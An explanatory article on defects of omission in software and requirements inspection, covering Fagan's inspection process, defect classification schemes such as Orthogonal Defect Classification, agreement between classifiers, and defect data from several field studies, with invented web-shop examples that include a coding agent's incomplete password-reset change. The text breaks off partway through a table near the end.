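# Defects of Omission in Software and Requirements Inspection

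## What a defect of omission is and how inspections look for defects

A defect of omission is something that a specification or program should contain but does not, such as a missing requirement, branch or check for a failure. A defect of commission is content that is wrong, contradictory, ambiguous or unneeded. The terms come from religion. The programmer John D. Cook points out that the Book of Common Prayer has worshippers confess to having "left undone those things which we ought to have done".

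Besides testing, the usual defence against both kinds of defect is to have people read the documents and code. An inspection is a planned reading to find defects, with assigned roles, a record of the findings and a check on the repairs. Inspectors may read a requirements specification, which states what a system must do and against which people judge its design and code. They may also read the code itself, which today usually reaches them as a pull request, a proposed change that its author submits for review before anyone merges it into the project. Reviewers see the change as a diff, which marks added lines with a plus sign and removed lines with a minus sign. The author may be a person or a coding agent, a language model that reads a repository, edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task.

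*Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1982) illustrates the distinction with short code examples. Writing `A = B * C` where the program needs `A = B + C` is an error of commission. Errors of omission include writing only `A = B` in the same place, or leaving a required parameter out of a subroutine call. For requirements, *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter and Votta) counts as omission any important information that the author left unstated. *Persistent Software Errors* (Glass, 1981) describes omitted logic as code less complex than the problem requires. Each definition depends on something outside the text, such as what the program needs, what information is important or what the problem requires, so a reader can't tell from `A = B` alone that `C` is missing.

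### Three levels of omission

In the magazine column *Faults of Omission*, Marick (2000) distinguishes requirements, design and coding omissions. A requirements omission is a requirement that nobody wrote down. A design omission is a written requirement that the design leaves out. A coding omission is behaviour that the design includes but the code lacks.

The level matters because it determines what a reader can compare the text with. Readers can find a coding omission by checking the code against the design, and a design omission by checking the design against the specification. The requirements have no document above them, so to find an omission there, the reader has to know something about the users or the setting that the specification leaves out. Approval of the specification is weak evidence that it is complete. Michael Fagan (2002), in *A History of Software Inspections*, recalls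 that at IBM in the 1970s a specification counted as finished once people had signed it off, and that they often signed because the deadline had arrived, rarely with a clear understanding of the contents. The design and code can then match an incomplete specification exactly.

### An example

Suppose a web shop asks a coding agent to let customers reset a forgotten password. (The example is invented.) The request lists four requirements:

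1. A customer who follows the link in the reset email can choose a new password.
2. The link stops working 30 minutes after the shop sends it.
3. The new password has at least 12 characters.
4. The link works only once.

People also sometimes reset a password because someone else has got into their account, and they assume the reset will log the intruder out. Nobody wrote down this expectation, and the reset has to end any session still open on another device to meet it.

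The shop already sends the emails. The agent opens a pull request with this diff:

```
+ def reset_password(token, new_password):
+     link = find_reset_link(token)
+     if link is None or link.age_in_minutes() > 30:
+         return error("This link is no longer valid.")
+     if len(new_password) < 12:
+         return error("Use at least 12 characters.")
+     link.user.set_password(new_password)
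+     return ok("Your password has changed.")
```

A reviewer goes through a change line by line, checking that the code handles a link that doesn't exist, that the comparison is the right way round, that the limit is in minutes, and that a password of exactly 12 characters is accepted. The checks all pass and every line does what it appears to do, so the reviewer approves the change.

A reviewer with the request beside the diff works in the other direction, from each requirement to the lines that meet it. The first three requirements have matching lines, but the fourth has none. The existing function `find_reset_link` might delete each link as it returns it, so the reviewer opens that function and sees that it only looks the link up. Anyone who gets hold of the email within half an hour can therefore use the link again. An experienced reviewer might have caught this without the request by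 remembering that reset links should be single-use, but that also means comparing the diff with something outside it.

Both reviewers miss that the password reset leaves existing sessions open, because the diff matches the request exactly. Only someone who asks what a customer wants from a password reset will notice the gap. In Marick's terms, the missing sign-out is a requirements omission. The reusable link is a coding omission, or a design omission if the agent wrote a plan first and the plan lacked the single-use rule.

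### Why omissions are hard to see

A reader can often find a wrong line by examining it, but can find a missing line only by comparing what is there with what should be. This difference is a matter of degree, as two tasks from *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing coding agents, show. Both contain what the study calls silent defects, which produce incorrect results but pass the checks that run before code is merged. In one task, the program totals what members owe, but the code ignores refunds instead of subtracting them. The requirement that a charge and an equal refund come to zero reveals the defect. In the other, the program merges overlapping class times, but the code has `<=` where it needs `<`, so it also merges back-to-back classes. This second defect is one of commission, and the faulty symbol is visible, yet it looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that back-to-back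 classes must stay separate. Finding a defect of commission can therefore take outside knowledge too, although the reader has a particular place to suspect.

Testing has the same difficulty. Cook observes that a programmer who didn't think of a case when writing the code is unlikely to think of it when writing the tests. A commenter on his post objects that writing the tests first does help. The objection seems right, because a person testing finished code tends to base the tests on that code, while writing the tests first requires starting from what the program should do. Automatic fault localization ranks a program's statements by how suspicious they look given which tests fail, so it can't rank a statement that is missing. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey, reports that faults of omission are generally difficult to locate with such methods.

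Human readers are also bad at finding omissions, and lack of context seems to be a large part of the reason. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) describes detection rates for omissions as very low, especially when the omission comes from misreading the situation. In *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (2022), which concerns inspections of code that had already been reviewed and tested, a lead engineer said that business-logic faults were hard to identify "since we have little understanding of the project background". This is one interviewee's opinion, but the line-by-line reviewer in the password example is in the same position.

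Omissions can be hard to find even with the reference to hand. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave language models a diff and a copy with some of the changed lines deleted, then asked which lines were missing. None of the 14 models scored above 40 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they tried all scored at least 86 percent. Those models are long out of date, and their scores are only of historical interest. More interestingly, a visible placeholder at each gap raised performance by 35.7 percent on average.

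Some notations provide that kind of placeholder by design. Wayne, in *Modeling Missing Requirements*, writes requirements as a decision table, with a row for each combination of inputs. A contradiction appears as two rows with the same inputs and different outputs, and a missed requirement appears as a missing row. His example has four types of shop item and four ranges of days left, so a reader can check that all sixteen combinations are covered. The method only works for inputs that somebody thought to include. If there is a fifth type of item, or the outcome also depends on something other than type and days left, the table can cover all sixteen combinations and still miss requirements.

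### Fagan's inspection process

Fagan moved to software in 1971 from hardware engineering, where a mistake cast in silicon meant scrapping the parts. As Fagan tells it, he had formed teams of engineers to examine hardware designs after exhaustive testing, and they found many defects that the tests had missed. He then tried the same thing on programs. In 1976 Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, set out a process with five operations:

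1. **Overview.** The designer explains the work to the team, including its logic, its data and its links to other modules.
2. **Preparation.** Each participant studies the documents alone, along with a ranking of the error types that recent inspections found most often.
3. **Inspection meeting.** The team goes through the material together to find errors, and does not stop to work out solutions.
4. **Rework.** The designer or coder resolves every problem in the meeting's report.
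5. **Follow-up.** The moderator confirms the repairs. If more than five percent of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

IBM's 1977 manual *Inspections in Application Development* adds a planning step at the start, in which the moderator schedules the meetings and makes sure everyone has the materials.

Fagan considered four people a good team: a moderator, the designer, the coder who turns the design into code, and the tester. The moderator runs the inspection and is a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project. If one person both designed and coded the program, that person takes the designer's role and a programmer from a similar project takes the coder's. One reason to use a team is that a lone inspector finds only 20 to 40 percent of the errors in a code module, according to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*. Team inspections take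 a lot of time, however. Fagan estimated 90 to 100 person-hours for a single inspection of systems software, from overview to follow-up. He also advised against meetings longer than two hours, because error detection declined after that.

At the meeting, a reader chosen by the moderator paraphrases the material aloud. In a design inspection, the reader is usually the coder, who describes how he will implement the design. The reader covers every piece of logic and takes every branch at least once, and the higher-level documents must be in the room. The moderator records each error's type and severity, and whether something is missing, wrong or extra.

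According to the IBM manual, someone other than the author does the reading because the author's own interpretation could cover up an error, and the reader's paraphrase keeps the others alert and lets the author hear whether the material makes sense to someone else. Paraphrasing probably also helps reveal omissions, because a coder who has to say what the program will do on every branch is likely to get stuck at a branch the design doesn't cover.

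The team has a chance of finding omissions because it compares the material with higher-level documents. During preparation, inspectors check that the material matches the output of the previous phase. For detailed design inspections, the manual emphasizes omissions, since experience had shown that most of the problems found there were of that kind. Similarly, 14 of the 19 questions in Fagan's sample checklist for design logic are under the heading "missing". In a code inspection, the team compares code and design statement by statement, but the manual emphasizes wrong code rather than missing code, probably because an earlier inspection had already searched the design for gaps.

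Fagan's definition of an error covers more than any of these comparisons. It includes any condition that causes a malfunction or prevents the program from achieving "expected or previously specified results". Because results can be expected without being specified, the definition includes the open sessions in the password example, which no document mentions. But a team that only compares each document with the one above it has no step that would lead it to consider those sessions.

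### Measuring how much an inspection finds

To judge an inspection, Fagan defined its error detection efficiency:

efficiency = (errors found by the inspection ÷ total errors in the product before the inspection) × 100

The numerator is easy to count, but nobody knows the denominator, because it includes errors that no one has found yet. In practice, people add the errors found later to those found by inspection and treat the sum as the total. Fagan's example is a COBOL program at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, later testing found another 8, and the first six months of use revealed no more. Inspections therefore found 38 of the 46 known errors per thousand statements, or 82 percent. If another ten per thousand remained undiscovered, the true figure would be 38 out of 56, or 68 percent. Undiscovered errors can only lower the result, so 82 percent is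 best read as an upper limit.

Omissions may distort the figure more than other defects, because a missing behaviour can go unnoticed for a long time. If an intruder stays signed in to a customer's account at the web shop after the reset, the customer may never learn why, and the defect then never enters the total.

Fagan also used the formula to estimate how many errors remain. If inspections usually find half the errors and this one found ten in a module, about ten remain. The estimate is a useful warning to a project manager, but it assumes that efficiency stays fairly constant from one inspection to the next. The figure of one half also has to come from earlier totals, which have the same gap.

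Controlled experiments reduce the problem but do not remove it. Porter and Votta calculate a reviewer's detection rate by dividing the number of defects the reviewer found by the number known to be in the specification. They planted no defects and instead counted those they had found through their own reading, which were 42 in one specification and 26 in another. An omission that they and their reviewers all overlooked did not affect anyone's detection rate.

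## How classification schemes record missing content

Fagan's efficiency formula counts omissions together with all other errors. Someone has to label each error as missing content or something else to find out how many are omissions. Every reported percentage of omissions therefore depends on which labels the classifier could choose from and whether the classifier had already seen the repair.

### The main schemes

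The sample checklist for design logic illustrates Fagan's three labels, "missing", "wrong" and "extra". Under "missing", inspectors ask whether the design defines all constants, whether it stores values after calculating them, and whether it checks every value that a keyword can take. Under "wrong", they ask whether a comparison of two bytes should cover all the bits. The only question under "extra" is whether every block in the design is necessary. The distinction between "missing" and "wrong" is a little unclear, because a check that covers too few values comes under "missing" while a comparison that covers too few bits comes under "wrong".

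For requirements, Porter and Votta used a finer scheme that builds on taxonomies by Basili and Weiss and by Schneider and colleagues. It has four classes on each side:

| Omission | Commission |
|---|---|
| Missing functionality: what the system should do | Ambiguous information |
| Missing performance: how fast or how well it should do it | Inconsistent information |
| Missing interface: how it communicates with things outside it | Incorrect or extra functionality |
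| Missing environment: the hardware, software and people it will run with | Information in the wrong section |

The unmentioned sign-out in the password example counts as missing functionality, but other cases are less clear. If a specification says that a reset link expires "quickly", one reviewer may call the sentence ambiguous and another may say that a performance figure is missing.

The most influential scheme for code is IBM's Orthogonal Defect Classification, or ODC. Feinbube, Tröger and Polze (2016), in *The landscape of software failure cause models*, reviewed 156 papers on the causes of software failure and found that most took their basic terms from either ODC or the definitions of the engineering association IEEE. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, designed it to show a development team which part of its process needed attention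 while the project was still running. Each defect gets one of eight types:

- **Function:** a significant capability is at fault, and the repair needs a formal design change.
- **Algorithm:** a task works incorrectly or inefficiently, and a programmer can repair it without changing the design.
- **Assignment:** a few lines are at fault, such as those that initialise a data structure.
- **Checking:** the program fails to validate data properly before using it.
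- **Interface:** components communicate incorrectly.
- **Timing/serialization:** the program manages shared or real-time resources badly.
- **Build/package/merge:** the mistake lies in version control or in how the team assembled the product.
- **Documentation:** the mistake is in publications or maintenance notes.

Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) assigns each defect a type, such as function. If function defects keep turning up in the final tests, the team should review the design rather than test harder. Within each type, the classifier also records whether something was missing or incorrect, in a field called the qualifier. Later versions of ODC add a third value, extraneous.

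Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues describe an extension of ODC that names the missing piece of code in *Field Studies on Resilience*. They read the patches for 668 faults discovered after release in 12 open-source programs, including the text editor Vim and the Linux kernel. They first gave each fault an ODC type, then decided whether a programming construct, such as a statement, an expression or a function call, was missing, wrong or extraneous. Finally, they described the construct and its surroundings, which produced entries such as "missing function call". They needed this detail for fault injection, which tests how well a system copes with realistic faults deliberately put into a program, because imitating an omission requires specifying which code to remove.

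### One defect, several labels

Suppose the web shop's specification says that orders of 50 euros or more ship free within the country. (This example is invented too.) The code is:

```
def shipping_cost(order):
    if order.total >= 50:
        return 0
    return STANDARD_RATE
```

The IF statement tests one condition where it needs two, so customers abroad also get free shipping. The test of the destination is missing, but it is just as true that the code has the wrong test for free shipping. Basili and Perricone would presumably call it an omission, because the code is short of a term in the same way as `A = B` is when the program needs `A = B + C`. The other schemes allow either answer:

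| Scheme | Case for an omission | Case for a commission |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or extra | Missing: the code doesn't check every value that matters | Wrong: the code doesn't test the correct condition |
| Requirements taxonomy, if the specification also leaves out "within the country" | Missing functionality: the rule for orders abroad is absent | Incorrect functionality: the specification promises free shipping to everyone |
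| ODC | Checking, missing | Checking, incorrect |
| Constructs in the code | Part of a logical condition is missing | The branch uses a wrong logical expression |

Fagan's own sample error list has the same difficulty. Of its seven errors from a code inspection, only one, a program description that needs expanding, is marked as missing. Two errors marked "wrong" could also be labelled missing. The design does not handle a period in a last name, and the program runs a name check one time too few. Relabelling both would raise the missing errors from one in seven to three in seven without finding anything new.

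Suppose a project has 100 defects, of which 40 are clearly omissions, 40 are clearly something else, and 20 could be called either missing or wrong. The omission share is 60 percent if the classifiers call those 20 missing and 40 percent if they call them wrong. If they can apply both labels to each of the 20, omissions account for 60 of the 120 labels, or 50 percent.

Totals in real studies also depend on whether defects are classed as missing or wrong. Duraes and colleagues classed 429 faults, 64 percent of their total, as missing constructs. Of these, 113 were missing checks, a class that includes both absent IF statements and absent parts of conditions. Moving all 113 to "wrong" would cut the share to 47 percent. Moving every one would be unreasonable, since it's hard to describe an absent IF statement as wrong, but much of the range between the two figures is open to argument. Such defects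 aren't rare, either. Chillarege and colleagues mention a comparison of two IBM database systems in which assignment and checking defects dominated the faults found late in the products' lives. They explain that these defects are often a few lines of code that ignore a condition or assign a wrong value.

### Classifying from the repair

In Fagan's process, the moderator labels an error at the meeting, before anyone has repaired it. In ODC, the programmer who makes the correction usually chooses the defect type, based on that correction. According to an article on AgileConnection, the person who supplies the fix also chooses the qualifier when closing the defect, recording whether the design or code was missing or incorrect.

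Chillarege and colleagues argue for classifying a defect by its fix, because programmers can report what they have just changed much more easily than the stage at which the defect entered the product. Identifying the stage requires them to step back from the work and speculate, and their answers vary a lot in accuracy. The argument is convincing for the defect's type but weaker for the missing or incorrect label, because the same defect can have several good repairs.

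One programmer might repair the shipping function by extending the condition:

```
- if order.total >= 50:
+ if order.total >= 50 and order.is_domestic:
      return 0
```

Another might deal with foreign orders first:

```
+ if not order.is_domestic:
+     return STANDARD_RATE
  if order.total >= 50:
      return 0
```

Both versions charge every customer the same amount. But the programmer who extended the condition changed a faulty line, so has a reason to record the defect as "incorrect", while the one who added two lines has a reason to record it as "missing".

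Two inventors at IBM turned this tendency into a formula. Bellucci and Portaluri (2010), in *System and Process for Automatic Calculation of Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) Fields*, a patent application, propose software that fills in the qualifier by counting the lines in the repair:

- **Missing:** inserted lines > modified lines + deleted lines
- **Incorrect:** modified lines > inserted lines + deleted lines
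- **Extraneous:** deleted lines > inserted lines + modified lines

Under these rules, the shipping defect is classified as "incorrect" if the programmer extends the condition, since that repair modifies one line and inserts none. Handling foreign orders first inserts two lines and modifies none, so the same defect is classified as "missing". A third programmer might put a new IF statement inside the existing one, which inserts one line and indents another. If the software counts the indented line as modified, there are as many inserted lines as modified ones, and no rule applies.

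The rules can also misclassify an error of commission as an omission. If a programmer replaces a faulty 20-line calculation with a correct 25-line one, the insertions outnumber the deletions and the software records "missing". The same happens when someone corrects one operator and adds a couple of lines of logging. Developers can overrule the result, because Bellucci and Portaluri intend the values only as defaults, but it is unclear how often busy developers would do so.

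The line counts also affect whether a defect is attributed to the requirements or the design. In the same application, a function defect is recorded as a requirements defect if its qualifier is "missing" and as a design defect if its qualifier is "incorrect". A function defect repaired by inserting 30 lines is therefore attributed to the people who wrote the requirements, and one repaired by modifying 30 existing lines is attributed to the designers, even if nobody has read the specification.

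Naming constructs is more robust than counting lines. Basso, Moraes and colleagues applied the construct scheme to 574 faults in Java programs in *An Investigation of Java Faults Operators Derived from a Field Data Study*, and their list includes entries that fit the longer repairs of the shipping function. The two lines for foreign orders would be a "missing if construct plus statements", and the IF inside the other IF would be a "missing if construct around statements". Extending the condition supplies a missing part of a logical condition. All three repairs can count as omissions, although the ODC type changes from checking to algorithm when the programmer adds the two lines. The scheme still doesn't settle whether the original condition is incomplete or wrong.

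A patch may also contain more than the repair. Basso and colleagues compared successive releases of six programs, used the change logs to identify bug fixes, and assumed that the differing code fragments corrected faults. They sensibly left out new declarations of classes and variables, because a declaration alone needn't correct anything, but other additions that accompanied a fix could still have been counted as missing constructs.

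A patch also cannot show which document was at fault. Duraes and colleagues assumed that the requirements and specifications were correct, so they treated every fault as a failure of the code to implement them. If the web shop later released a patch that signs out other devices after a password reset, their method would classify the fault as missing code, even though the omission was in the requirements.

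A classification scheme can limit the effect of repair style by choosing a standard repair. Freie Universität Berlin's *On Defect Taxonomies*, a draft scheme, defines a defect as a deviation from the most similar correct document. For the shipping function, that document is probably the version with the longer condition, however the programmer repaired the code. But similarity depends on the unit of comparison. The correct version has a different line if the two are compared line by line, but it only adds `and order.is_domestic` if they are compared character by character, which makes the defect a pure omission.

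It seems better to classify a defect by comparing the code with the requirement. If the specification names two conditions and the code tests only one, the code omits the other, regardless of how someone later repairs it. The reviewer in the password example made this comparison by reading the request alongside the diff. The comparison takes longer than reading a patch and requires a specification, which the projects that supply most patches may not have.

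### How far classifiers agree

If two people label the same defects independently, some of their labels will match by luck. Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the proportion of defects on which the two people agree, and Pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

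El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, measured agreement between inspectors (kappa) during real code inspections at a German company. The inspectors worked in pairs, and each classified defects alone before the meeting, using 11 types adapted from ODC. Kappa was 0.66 for one pair, based on 99 defects both inspectors had found, and 0.82 for the other, based on 41. The study treats values above 0.6 as good and above 0.75 as excellent. The first pair had trouble telling "data" defects from "assignment" defects, and merging the two classes raised its kappa to 0.73.

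These figures cover only the 140 defects that both inspectors found, out of 605 that the pairs logged. El Emam and Wieczorek therefore simulated the labels that each inspector would have given to the defects that only the other had found. Kappa almost always stayed above 0.6. The result is encouraging, though nearly half of the larger set of defects concerned documentation, which is probably one of the easier types to recognise.

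In *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, Falessi and Cantone gave 112 second-year students six hours of training, then asked them to classify the defects in 24 short pieces of C++ and Java code. Each piece had one planted defect and comments that showed the fix. On average, 69 percent of the answers matched the most common answer for the defect, and there was a 43 percent chance that two students' answers differed. Students who were unsure could give two types or none, but 97 percent of the time they gave exactly one. Most of the disagreement was therefore between students who thought they knew the answer, so a record of their labels would have shown little sign of doubt.

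Experience probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. The inspectors were classifying defects they had found themselves, with a checklist, in their own company's code. Falessi and Cantone also describe an earlier experiment in which eight people with at least a master's degree but little practice in classifying defects labelled 30 of them. Its results also suggested that the labels might be subjective.

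None of these figures measures how reliable an omission percentage is, because the studies by El Emam and Wieczorek and by Falessi and Cantone tested agreement on a defect's type, not on whether it was labeled missing or incorrect. Checking defects had the highest agreement of any type in the students' experiment, at 83 percent. But even if everyone agreed that the shipping defect is a checking defect, they could still split evenly over whether to label it missing or incorrect.

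A label with only two values also needs high raw agreement to reach a good kappa. Suppose two people each call 60 of 100 defects missing and the other 40 wrong, and they agree on 80 of the 100. By chance they would agree on 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or 0.58, just short of "good". Both report that 60 percent of the defects are omissions, although they disagree about a fifth of the defects. Two projects with similar percentages may therefore be classifying defects differently.

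Overlapping labels often cause disagreement. In the study by Feinbube and colleagues, two of the reviewers independently marked what kind of failure model each of the 156 papers contained. Their first answers differed for 73 papers, though they always had something in common. For one paper, one reviewer marked faults, and the other marked both faults and the conditions that activate them. They settled the differences in a joint session. People who classify defects can do the same, as long as the project keeps the original descriptions.

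### Labels that never reached the database

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had inspectors label defects as missing, wrong or extra on their forms, but entered only the defects' severity and checklist category into its database. Kelly, Sherif and Hops, in *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, analysed 203 inspections that JPL held between 1987 and 1990. Only 34 of them were of source code, and most of the rest covered requirements, designs and test plans, so the database would have been an unusually good source on omissions in documents if it had included the labels. Kelly, Sherif and Hops explain that the label was less critical to the institution, although they found it useful for guiding repairs.

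The database did keep "completeness" as a checklist category, and it was among the five most common. But it is a poor substitute for the label, because defects categorized as "functionality", "traceability" or "level of detail" can also involve missing content. The completeness figure may therefore leave out many omissions.

JPL's procedure also kept some omissions out of the count. If inspectors noticed a defect in a higher-level document than the one they were inspecting, they recorded it as an open issue and sent it to a board that controlled changes. Kelly and colleagues didn't learn the board's decisions in time for their analysis, so they left these issues out. If someone inspecting the password-reset code under this procedure had asked why the requirements didn't mention open sessions, the question would have become an open issue, and the study's defect counts would not have included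 the omission even though the inspection had found it.

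## What defect records from real projects show

JPL's database lost its labels, but other projects kept records that let researchers count omissions. The reported share of defects that were omissions ranges from about 30 to 64 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted. The records are weaker evidence on whether omissions survive longer than other defects, because most of the records cover only one stage of a project.

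### Two aircraft systems

Glass wanted to know which errors go undetected until software is in operation. He took the 100 most recent errors from each of two military aircraft systems already in production. Project A had about half a million instructions and 150 programmers at its peak, and project B had about 100,000 instructions and 30 programmers. Each error had a form on which a user described the symptom and a programmer described the cause and correction. Glass read the original handwritten forms because clerks who encode reports for a database can lose information. He excluded hardware faults and requests for changes that were not errors.

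Glass avoided existing classification schemes in case they didn't suit errors of this kind. Each error went into a category that an earlier error had suggested, or started a new one, and it could count in several. These are some of the results:

| Category | Project A | Project B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted logic | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Failure to reset data | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Regression (a correction caused a new error) | 5 | 12 | 17 |
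| Wrong documentation, correct software | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Inadequate requirements | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Faulty patch | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Wrong comment in the code | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| IF statement too simple | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Reference to the wrong variable | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Failure to initialise data | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Omitted logic is easily the largest category, at 30 percent of the errors. Glass notes that errors in three other categories are almost always cases of omitted logic too: failures to reset data, failures to initialise data, and IF statements that are too simple. Adding all three to the 60 omitted-logic errors gives 99, or about half of the total, but counts some errors twice. For example, one of the forms he reproduces belongs under both "omitted logic" and "IF statement too simple". Missing code therefore accounts for between 30 and 50 percent of the errors, and probably nearer 30 if Glass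 tallied the overlapping categories as his note implies.

The two projects also had different rules about what to report. Glass presumes that project A didn't allow patches, which were temporary changes to the machine code, and didn't file reports about comments. If project B had done the same, its share of omitted logic would have been 24 of 78, or 31 percent, assuming that no error counted as both a patch and a comment. That is much closer to project A's 36 percent, though the quality of the software would have been the same.

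Glass places most of these errors where detailed design blends into code, so they are hard to assign to one of Marick's levels. He thinks the programmers struggled to keep track of how the many parts of a large system affected one another. One programmer apparently agreed, giving the cause of an error as "insufficient brain power applied during design".

### How 35 percent became three quarters

Twenty years later, Glass's magazine column *Frequently Forgotten Fundamental Facts about Software Engineering* (2001) attributed roughly 35 percent of software defects to missing logic paths and another 40 percent to "the execution of a unique combination of logic paths". The column gives no study, sample or method for either number. *'Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering' by Robert Glass* (2017), an online summary of his later book, lists the same percentages as Fact 33, so the book repeats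 them without adding evidence.

The 35 percent may come from the aircraft systems. If the 27 errors in documentation and comments are left out, omitted logic accounts for 60 of 173 errors, which is 35 percent. This is only a guess, and nothing in the 1981 categories would produce the 40 percent. The column's numbers are probably rough. In the column, a 10 percent increase in a problem's complexity doubles the complexity of the software, but in the 1981 paper and the summary of the book, it takes a 25 percent increase.

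A popular version of the claim, that three quarters of bugs are omissions, comes from a blogger's reading of Glass's column that adds its 35 percent and 40 percent figures together. But Glass put the two groups side by side because tests can execute every line of a program and still miss both.

A combination of paths can be faulty even when nothing is missing. In another invented example, the web shop ships orders of 50 euros or more for free and accepts vouchers worth 10 euros. One test covers a 30-euro item bought with a voucher, and another covers a 60-euro item bought without one. Together the tests run every line, but neither reveals that the code checks the total before it subtracts the voucher. A customer who uses a voucher on a 55-euro item therefore pays 45 euros and still gets free shipping. Both steps are in the code but in the wrong order, so this is a defect of commission. Other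 faulty combinations may well be omissions, but we can't tell from the column how many.

### Repairs to open-source programs

The highest measured share of missing constructs is 64 percent, which Durães and colleagues report for faults repaired after release. Durães and Madeira (2006) first described the field study behind these data in *Emulation of Software Faults*. Vim supplied 249 of the 668 faults, but the share is still 65 percent without it. Among the six programs with at least 50 faults, the share ranges from 44 percent in the text editor Joe to 82 percent in ScummVM, which runs adventure games.

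The share also depends strongly on the type of fault:

| ODC type | Missing | Wrong | Extraneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 222 | 40 | 6 |
| Checking | 113 | 53 | 1 |
| Assignment | 62 | 70 | 11 |
| Function | 21 | 20 | 0 |
| Interface | 11 | 38 | 0 |

Algorithm faults account for over half of the omissions. They include 80 missing IF statements, along with the statements under them, and 71 missing function calls. For assignment and interface faults, wrong code was more common than missing code. A project with mostly those two types of fault could have a much smaller share of omissions, even if its programmers were no less forgetful.

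Duraes and colleagues also compared their results with those of Christmansson and Chillarege (1996), who studied faults in one release of a large IBM operating system. The two sets of faults have a similar mix of types. With timing faults left out, for example, algorithm faults make up 40 percent of the open-source set and 43 percent of IBM's. Duraes and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the mix holds for other programs. But they compared only the types, so we can't tell whether 64 percent of the IBM faults were omissions.

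### Errors found before testing

Glass counted defects that had escaped testing, as did Duraes and colleagues. Fagan reports errors found at an earlier stage, in the COBOL program at Aetna. Two programmers wrote its eight modules, which had 4,439 statements, and teams of three to five people inspected the design and then the code. They found 38 errors per thousand statements, or about 169 in total. About half were logic errors, and according to a footnote, most of these were "missing rather than due to incorrect design".

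Missing logic therefore made up more than a quarter, and at most about half, of the errors the inspections found. The total share of omissions could be higher, because the footnote does not break down the errors outside logic. But Fagan's inspectors used checklists that dealt mostly with missing things, which would tend to make them find more omissions. One small program is also weak evidence for a general claim, though it does show that omissions can be common among errors caught early.

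### Gaps in the design as a cause of faults

If a document omits a case, the programmer may write no code for it, or may guess and write the wrong code. Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, asked developers at AT&T about the causes of faults in one release of a system with at least a million lines of C. For each fault found in testing, the person responsible for the modification request when it was closed received a questionnaire. Developers returned about 68 percent of the questionnaires, answering between one and nine months after the repair. Management insisted that responses be anonymous and voluntary and allowed no manual checks, so Perry and Stieg couldn't verify the answers.

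Interface faults, which involve structures that a module uses but that lie outside it, made up 49 percent of the design and coding faults. This figure is weak evidence about omissions, because an interface fault can be either a wrong value passed to another module or a value that was never passed. In the open-source data, interface faults classed as wrong outnumbered those classed as missing by 38 to 11, although ODC defines interface faults more narrowly.

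Omissions appear in a separate question on underlying causes. "Incomplete/omitted design" was the most common answer, at 25.2 percent, and "incomplete/omitted requirements" accounted for another 5.4 percent, for a total of about 31 percent. The true figure could be higher, since 20.5 percent of the answers gave no cause. A further 17.8 percent gave the cause as a lack of knowledge, defined in the questionnaire as not realizing that one needed to know something. Some of those developers may have been working from documents that left the information out, and others may not have read the documents.

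The 5.4 percent figure probably understates omissions in the requirements. The detailed questionnaire covered only design and coding faults, so it excluded faults that developers had already traced to the requirements. Those faults made up 4.9 percent of all modification requests, compared with 28.8 percent for design and coding faults.

Perry and Stieg also asked how hard each fault was to find, on a scale from 1 (easy) to 4 (very difficult). Faults due to omitted design and those due to omitted requirements both averaged 1.43, so they were practically no harder to find than faults due to ambiguous design (1.41) or ambiguous requirements (1.40). The developers were rating how hard it was to reproduce a failure and locate its cause after somebody had reported a problem. A reviewer reading a change has no failure to start from, so these ratings don't measure how hard omissions are to see in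 review.

Based on the study's weights for repair time, faults from omitted design took an average of 6.5 days to fix and those from omitted requirements took 7.0 days, compared with 4.6 days for ambiguous design. Faults from ambiguous requirements took even longer, at 9.4 days, but made up only 2 percent of the total.

### Requirements omissions that never become defects

An omission enters these counts only if someone accepts it as a defect, which is a particular problem for missing requirements. Suppose a customer of the web shop complains that an intruder stayed signed in after a password reset. The developers check the specification, see that it never mentions open sessions, and reply that the software works as intended.

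Glass would have left out the complaint if the project had filed it as a change request. AT&T might have classified it under "no problems", a category for users' misunderstandings about what the system does, which made up 15.9 percent of all modification requests. Many of those users were no doubt mistaken, but some may have had a sensible expectation that nobody had written down.

Changes to the requirements document are better evidence of omissions, since people eventually have to add what they left out. Basili and Weiss (1981) used change data to assess a requirements document in *Evaluation of a Software Requirements Document by Analysis of Change Data*. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* similarly examines 588 requirements defects reported over four and a half years in an automotive project at Bosch. Incorrect and incomplete requirements together accounted for 61 percent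 of the defects, so incomplete requirements alone accounted for at most that share. Incompleteness and inconsistency were the most expensive defects to fix, which is consistent with the long repair times at AT&T.

### Whether omissions persist

Omissions plausibly last longer than other defects, because tests tend to overlook the same cases as the code. Glass's study of "persistent" errors can't confirm this, because it sampled only defects found late. Confirming it would require comparing the fraction of omissions that escaped early detection with the fraction of other defects that did.

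Suppose a project has 1,000 defects. Inspections and tests find 900 of them, and users find the other 100, of which 30 are omissions. The late share is then 30 percent, the same as Glass's figure for omitted logic. What it means depends entirely on the 900:

| Omissions among the 900 found early | Omissions that escaped | Other defects that escaped |
|---|---|---|
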